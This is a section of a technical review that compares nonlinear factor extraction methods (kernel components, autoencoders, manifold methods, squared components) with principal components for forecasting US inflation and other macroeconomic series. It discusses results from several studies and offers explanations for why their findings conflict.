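Combining forecasts avoids having to choose a single model. Hauzenberger and colleagues used dynamic model averaging, which weights each model by its past predictive likelihoods and discounts older results. With a monthly discount factor of 0.99, for example, a result from five years ago counts 55% as much as the latest one. They used the first 24 forecasts to set the weights and evaluated the combination on the rest, from 2002 onwards. To test whether nonlinear compression helped, the forecaster can build a second combination without the nonlinear methods and test the difference in performance between the two, because a combination that includes those methods may forecast well without their help.

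## Results of replacing linear compression with nonlinear compression

Only a few studies have compared nonlinear factors with principal components in the same linear forecasting equation. Kernel components and autoencoders sometimes forecast much more accurately than linear factors, but the gains depend heavily on the forecast horizon and the settings. Manifold methods perform about as well as linear factors. Squares improved inflation forecasts in two tests but made forecasts much worse in a third.

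### The first tests

*Forecasting Economic Time Series Using Targeted Predictors* (Bai and Ng 2006), the working paper behind their 2008 article, compared quadratic components (the principal components of [X, X²]) with ordinary principal components. Bai and Ng chose inflation as the main target because it was a hard case for diffusion-index models, which had reduced its forecast errors much less than those of real variables such as industrial production.

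Bai and Ng's main gain came from dropping the series that did not help to predict the target and computing components from the rest, not from adding squares. This improved forecasts at every horizon, and adding squares as well "often leads to additional gains". The predictors that helped at all horizons were mostly housing starts and interest rates. Bai and Ng had also tried products of different series, which were much slower to compute and not noticeably better than squares alone. They set aside squared-data components, the components of X² alone, because these describe volatility and they wanted to forecast inflation itself.

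Giovannelli (2012), in *Nonlinear Forecasting Using Large Datasets*, tested replacing principal components with kernel components and replacing the linear forecasting equation with a neural network. He forecast industrial production and consumer prices 1 to 12 months ahead, using 131 predictors for the United States and 259 for the euro area. Kernel components forecast significantly better than linear ones, while the neural network only matched the linear equation. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues found gains from a nonlinear equation, but they used only linear factors, so their results do not show whether nonlinearity matters more in the factors or in the equation.

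### Kernel components for eight US series

Kutateladze took one target from each of the eight FRED-MD groups: real personal income, employment, housing starts, consumption, the M1 money stock, the federal funds rate, consumer prices and the S&P 500. He forecast each from the other 127 series at seven horizons, for January 1970 to April 2020. He used a short rolling window of 120 months minus the horizon. He extracted three factors, chose the lags and the number of factors with BIC, and fitted the forecasting equation by least squares without shrinkage.

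The table gives the lowest and highest mean squared error among the eight targets, relative to the same model with ordinary principal components. Values below 1 mean that nonlinear compression gave more accurate forecasts than linear compression.

| Method | 1 month | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid kernel | 0.99–1.01 | 0.86–0.96 | 0.80–0.98 |
| Gaussian kernel | 0.99–1.04 | 0.94–0.98 | 0.89–0.99 |
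| Quadratic components | 0.93–1.12 | 1.32–2.42 | 1.20–2.22 |
| Polynomial kernel | 1.07–1.97 | 1.33–2.57 | 1.23–2.86 |
| Squared factors | 0.99–1.35 | 1.18–2.52 | 19–386 |

Either the sigmoid or the Gaussian kernel had the lowest error in 53 of the 56 combinations of target and horizon. Neither kernel improved forecasts much one month ahead. Twelve months ahead, the sigmoid kernel's relative error averaged 0.91 over the eight targets, a reduction of about 5% in root error.

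The stock market result makes it doubtful that nonlinearity produced all of these gains. For the S&P 500 twelve months ahead, the sigmoid kernel had an error of 0.86 relative to the linear model. Kutateladze defines the target as the transformed series in a single month, which here is one month's stock return a year ahead. If the linear model had been as accurate as a constant forecast, the kernel model would have predicted 14% of the variance of that return, which is hard to believe. The linear model was probably less accurate than a constant forecast. With 108 months of data, 16 useless regressors would raise its expected squared error by about 18%, and a constant forecast would then have a relative error of 0.85. BIC usually keeps fewer regressors, but a few can do similar harm in months when the factors are extreme.

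The article does not include a constant forecast or an autoregression among its benchmarks. The kernel models beat linear factors used the way many forecasters would have used them, but for targets that are hard to predict, much of the gain may come from less overfitting.

Kutateladze left out polynomial kernels of lower and higher order than two because they forecast poorly. This is odd, because the only lower whole-number order is one, and a centred kernel of order one gives exactly the ordinary principal components. Either "poorly" meant no better than the benchmark, or his kernel and linear calculations differed in some numerical detail.

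The errors for squared factors at long horizons seem to come from a few very bad forecasts rather than steady inaccuracy. For employment 24 months ahead, the relative error was 386. One forecast in the 604-month test that missed by about 480 times the linear model's typical error would be enough to produce that figure.

### Real-time forecasts of US inflation

Hauzenberger and colleagues gave each method the latest 12 values of 104 series, or 1,248 columns in total. Every forecasting equation also contained 12 lags of inflation. The researchers used four versions of the equation, each combining constant or drifting coefficients with one of two kinds of shrinkage. The table shows the range of root mean squared errors across these four versions for 2000 to 2019, relative to an autoregression with constant coefficients.

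| Compression | Factors | One month | One quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary components | 5 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.90 |
| Ordinary components | 30 | 0.97–1.02 | 0.87–0.88 |
| Autoencoder, one layer | 5 | 0.97–0.99 | 0.89 |
| Autoencoder, one layer | 30 | 0.80–0.84 | 0.83–0.85 |
| Squared-data components | 5 | 0.89–0.92 | 0.76–0.81 |
| Squared-data components | 30 | 0.95–1.02 | 0.86–0.88 |
| Quadratic components | 5 | 0.90–0.93 | 0.79–0.84 |
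| Diffusion maps | 5, 15 or 30 | 0.97–1.03 | 0.86–0.89 |
| Locally linear embedding | 5, 15 or 30 | 0.97–1.02 | 0.87–0.89 |
| Isomap | 5, 15 or 30 | 0.97–1.01 | 0.85–0.87 |

One month ahead, the autoencoder with 30 factors was clearly the best, with a root mean squared error about 17% below the best linear result. One quarter ahead, the squared-data components that Bai and Ng had set aside were the best, with an error about 13% below the best linear result. An autoregression with drifting coefficients reached 0.89 at this horizon, so the linear factors added almost nothing to it.

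The two winning methods responded in opposite ways to the number of factors. The autoencoder gained nothing one month ahead with five factors but improved as factors were added. Squared-data components were best with five factors and lost their advantage over linear components with 30. Adding layers to the autoencoder did not help. With eight layers and 30 factors, its root error one month ahead was 0.95 to 0.99.

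Individually, the autoencoder's factors were poor predictors. Hauzenberger and colleagues found that, with 30 factors, the average correlation between a factor and inflation was 0.036 for the autoencoder and 0.108 for ordinary principal components. Thirty uncorrelated factors with a correlation of 0.036 each would explain only 4% of a target's variance, yet the autoencoder's mean squared error was about a third lower than the autoregression's. This comparison is rough because the correlations are with inflation, while the forecast target is the change in inflation, and because the equations were re-estimated in each window.

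A likely explanation is that the factors are correlated. Many of the 30 factors followed the same housing series with similar strength, and others followed interest-rate spreads. A small difference between two nearly identical factors can predict a target much better than either does alone. But coefficients on such differences are hard to estimate, which would fit the sharp jumps in accuracy when the number of factors changed.

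Hauzenberger and colleagues also replaced the factors with the five observed series that correlated most strongly with them. One month ahead, the autoencoder's advantage disappeared, and the root error was 0.98 or 0.99. One quarter ahead, regressions on the five series picked through the squared-data and quadratic components forecast the whole distribution almost as well as the components did. Their log scores were 36 to 44 points above the autoregression's, against 40 to 49 for the components. The five-series regressions gave worse point forecasts, with root errors between 0.93 and 1.09. Five well-chosen series therefore achieved much of the gain in the forecast distribution one quarter ahead without nonlinear factors in the regression.

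The two best methods also differed in how well they measured uncertainty. If a forecast distribution has the right width, the forecast errors divided by the predicted standard deviation have a variance of 1. One month ahead, this variance was 1.29 to 1.34 for the autoencoder with 30 factors, significantly above 1, so its errors were about 15% larger than its forecast distributions implied. For squared-data components with five factors, the variance was 1.03 to 1.07, closer to 1 than the autoregression's 1.17 to 1.19.

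### The pandemic and model averaging

The main test ended in 2019, and Hauzenberger and colleagues tested January to August 2020 separately, using models with 30 factors. In March 2020, the autoencoder models improved on the autoregression in all four versions of the equation, while the other methods did so less clearly when the coefficients were constant. Letting the coefficients drift improved the forecast distributions with every compression method. They link this to earlier findings that flexible models did well in the pandemic because they predicted a wider range of outcomes, which a model can do without better factors.

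The correlations for 2020 are also weak evidence. With five factors, the average correlation with inflation was 0.37 for diffusion maps, 0.32 for ordinary principal components and 0.09 for the autoencoder. In 12 months of data, two unrelated series have an average absolute correlation of about 0.24 by chance.

Hauzenberger and colleagues combined models by dynamic model averaging, which favours recently accurate models. They used a monthly discount factor of 0.97, which halves a result's weight in about two years. They chose it after comparing several values, so the combinations benefited somewhat from hindsight. One month ahead, the combination of all models had a root error of 0.82 or 0.83, against 0.81 for the single model with the best forecast distribution. One quarter ahead, both had 0.79. A combination of only five-factor models did worse, at about 0.93 one month ahead, which again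 shows how much the result depends on the large autoencoder.

The weights show when each method was useful. For most of the period, the autoencoder had most of the weight in the one-month combination. During the financial crisis, weight shifted towards squared-data and quadratic components. Ordinary principal components, the Gaussian kernel, locally linear embedding, Isomap and diffusion maps received almost no weight throughout. But the weights do not measure how much accuracy the nonlinear methods added, because there was no combination without them for comparison.

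### Other tests of autoencoders

A 2025 test by Luo and colleagues comes closest to checking the autoencoder result. In it, a plain autoencoder with five factors forecast less accurately than principal components for two of three targets. A five-factor autoencoder also brought no gain in the inflation test. The grouped sparse autoencoder in the same study by Luo and colleagues did produce a clearer price factor than principal components. Its correlations with the main price series were all above 0.75, while the linear factor had only one above 0.7. However, a linear model with the same grouping forecast nearly as well.

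Klieber (2023), in *Non-linear dimension reduction in factor-augmented vector autoregressions*, used simulated data to test when nonlinear factors help. Each of the 20 datasets had 20 series, 350 periods and three latent factors that influenced the series nonlinearly and sometimes took extreme values. She forecast the last 200 periods with the same type of vector autoregression, comparing factors from an autoencoder and locally linear embedding with principal components.

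| Method | Root error in crisis periods | Root error in calm periods |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.92 | 1.01 |
| Locally linear embedding | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The autoencoder forecast better than principal components in crises, including for series that had no extreme values themselves. In calm periods it forecast slightly worse.

The simulation's design favoured this outcome. The loadings were typically around 0.1 and the noise had a variance of 1, so the factors explained only a few per cent of each series' variance unless they were extreme, which left little for any method to find in calm periods. The simulation shows that an autoencoder can exploit nonlinear crises if they follow a stable pattern, but it does not show that real crises follow one. Klieber applied the methods to US data only to estimate the effects of economic shocks. Linear and nonlinear factors gave similar results on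 data up to 2019, but the nonlinear models gave more precise estimates when she included 2020.

Autoencoder factors also did better than principal components in a test on stock returns. Kim, Jeong and Jang (2025), in *Interpretable Deep Learning for Stock Returns*, forecast the returns of 4,683 US companies from company data and a compressed version of 123 macroeconomic series. Their network first predicts analysts' views of a company, such as their earnings forecasts, and then computes the expected return as a linear function of these predictions. A weight sets how much training emphasises matching the analysts.

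The macroeconomic series were compressed into 32 factors with either an autoencoder or principal components. With principal components, the accuracy of annual return forecasts fell steadily as the weight on analysts' views rose. With the autoencoder, accuracy peaked at a weight of about 0.4 and was much higher overall. The two versions predicted the analysts' views about equally well.

The result depends strongly on the number of factors. The table shows the out-of-sample R² for annual returns.

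| Autoencoder factors | No weight on analysts | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | −5.8% | −7.9% |
| 16 | 0.3% | 3.7% |
| 32 | 4.3% | 10.5% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 4.4% |

The comparison with principal components used 32 factors, the number that worked best for the autoencoder, and there is no similar search for the best number of components. The test also has few independent outcomes. All companies share the same macroeconomic factors in a given month, so despite the thousands of companies, the test years 2014 to 2023 contain only about ten independent annual outcomes for those factors to predict.

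Kim and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder may emphasise the features most relevant for predicting returns. That is unlikely, because they trained it only to reproduce the macroeconomic series, without using data on returns. A more modest explanation is that it discards less of the information in the series, or happens to scale it in a way that is easier for the network to use.

### Why the results on squares conflict

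Kutateladze notes that his results contradict those of Bai and Ng but agree with a 2016 comparison by Exterkate and colleagues. His results differ just as sharply from those of the inflation test.

| | Kutateladze | Hauzenberger and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | Eight series, in a single future month | Inflation over the next month or quarter |
| Forecast period | 1970 to April 2020 | 2000 to 2019 |
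| Data | One file from 2020 | The vintage for each date |
| Window | 96 to 119 months | 240 months |
| Factors | Three | 5, 15 or 30 |
| Coefficients | Least squares | Two kinds of shrinkage |
| Quadratic against ordinary components | Worse in 55 of 56 cases | Better with five factors, no better with 30 |

No study has changed these features one at a time, so most explanations of the conflict are conjectures. Existing results do rule out some of them.

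The choice of target does not fully explain this result. In Kutateladze's test, quadratic components had a relative error for consumer prices of 1.04 one month ahead and 2.03 three months ahead. They also failed for inflation, although he defined it differently.

The lack of shrinkage alone does not explain the poor results with squares either. Bai and Ng also fitted their equation by least squares and chose its terms with BIC, and adding squares often improved their forecasts. Shrinkage probably limits the damage, however. In the inflation test, equations with 30 squared-data components still had errors close to those of the autoregression, as one would expect if shrinkage had nearly removed useless factors. No one has compared forecasts using the same squares with and without shrinkage.

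Extreme months are a more plausible explanation. Suppose a forecasting equation contains one useless regressor, either a normally distributed factor or its square, and the forecaster estimates its coefficient from a window of independent, ordinary months. The table shows how much the estimation error adds to the squared forecast error, as a multiple of the unavoidable error.

| Latest value of the factor (standard deviations) | Factor, 108 months | Squared factor, 108 months | Squared factor, 240 months |
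|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| −5 | 0.23 | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| −10 | 0.93 | 45 | 20 |

In ordinary months, a useless squared factor adds no more error to the forecast than a useless linear factor, but in an extreme month it can ruin the forecast. Doubling the estimation window only halves the added error. An earlier extreme month in the window reduces it far more. If the 108 months included one other value of −5, the added error at −5 would fall from 2.7 to about 0.7, because the forecaster would have seen what follows such a month.

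This suggests that window length matters mainly because a short window may not contain a crisis. The US expansions of 1991 to 2001 and 2009 to 2020 each lasted at least ten years, so some of Kutateladze's windows contained no recession. Every 240-month window in the inflation test contained at least one. Boot and Keijsers varied the ratio of periods to series, but only for linear methods, so this explanation remains untested for squares.

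Kutateladze's results give the best evidence that extreme values matter. His methods used the same windows, targets and least-squares estimation. The three whose values grow without limit as the data become more extreme (quadratic components, squared factors and the polynomial kernel) did badly. The sigmoid and Gaussian kernels, whose values cannot exceed 1 in size, did well. But these two are also the only ones that become nearly linear when γ is close to zero, so his results cannot show whether they did well because they limit extreme values or because they can approximate a linear model.

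The number of factors and the scale of the squares may also have contributed. If the squares are not standardised, they can dominate the first few components, as seems to have happened in the inflation test. With five factors, the average correlation with inflation was 0.114 for quadratic components and 0.113 for squared-data components, and the highest correlations were 0.251 and 0.250, so the two methods apparently produced almost the same factors. Losing the linear factors may do little harm to an inflation equation that already contains 12 lags of inflation, but it may harm an equation for employment or income. Bai and Ng standardised their data before computing components, which would give the series and their squares equal weight, while Kutateladze describes standardising the series but not their squares.

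Losing the linear factors cannot fully explain relative errors above 2, because at worst it should make a forecast about as inaccurate as one that ignores the panel. Errors that large must come from coefficients and factor values that make the forecast worse than leaving the factors out.

The gain in the inflation test may come from one episode. With five factors, constant coefficients and the better kind of shrinkage, the root mean squared error one quarter ahead, relative to the autoregression's, was 0.76 for squared-data components and 0.90 for ordinary ones. Over 240 forecasts, the difference in total squared error is about 56 times the autoregression's mean squared error. Avoiding errors three times the typical size in six months would save 54. The financial crisis could have included such months, and it was the only time when squares received a large weight in the one-month combination.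 The published tables do not include results without those months.

Kutateladze's published script reproduces his results within a few hours, so a direct test would be quick. One could rerun it with windows of 120 and 240 months, with and without shrinkage, and with the factors capped at the largest value seen in the window. If capping alone restored the accuracy of forecasts that use squares, extreme values would be the main cause. If only longer windows restored it, the lack of earlier crises would be the more likely cause.

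### What follows for manifold methods

In the inflation test, diffusion maps, locally linear embedding and Isomap were about as accurate as ordinary principal components. One month ahead, their lowest root mean squared errors were 0.97, the same as for ordinary components, while an autoregression with drifting coefficients or the other kind of shrinkage had 0.98. None of the factors added much to the information in past inflation, so the test could hardly show whether some methods extracted more useful factors than others.

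One quarter ahead, Isomap was slightly more accurate than ordinary components (0.85 to 0.87, against 0.87 to 0.90), and squared-data components were far more accurate than both. If the squares captured something real about the financial crisis, the manifold methods missed most of it, although in principle they should be able to represent such a pattern. Noise in the distances between months is a plausible reason. In Klieber's simulations, locally linear embedding gained only 1% in crises where the autoencoder gained 8%, even though she designed the data to be nonlinear.

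The success of the sigmoid and Gaussian kernels does not carry over to manifold methods, although Kutateladze points out that locally linear embedding and Isomap are special cases of kernel principal components, each with its own measure of similarity. Part of the reason may be that he tuned γ on recent forecast errors, whereas the inflation test set the number of neighbours and the width of the diffusion map by automatic rules that did not depend on forecasts. Shrinkage may also have suppressed the later diffusion factors, which are small.

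Manifold methods therefore have no demonstrated advantage in forecasting, but the evidence against them is limited. It comes mainly from forecasts of one target, one month and one quarter ahead, in a period with one large crisis. A fairer test would forecast employment or production a year ahead, where the other nonlinear methods have gained most. It would also put the factors on a common scale and tune the neighbourhoods on past forecast errors.
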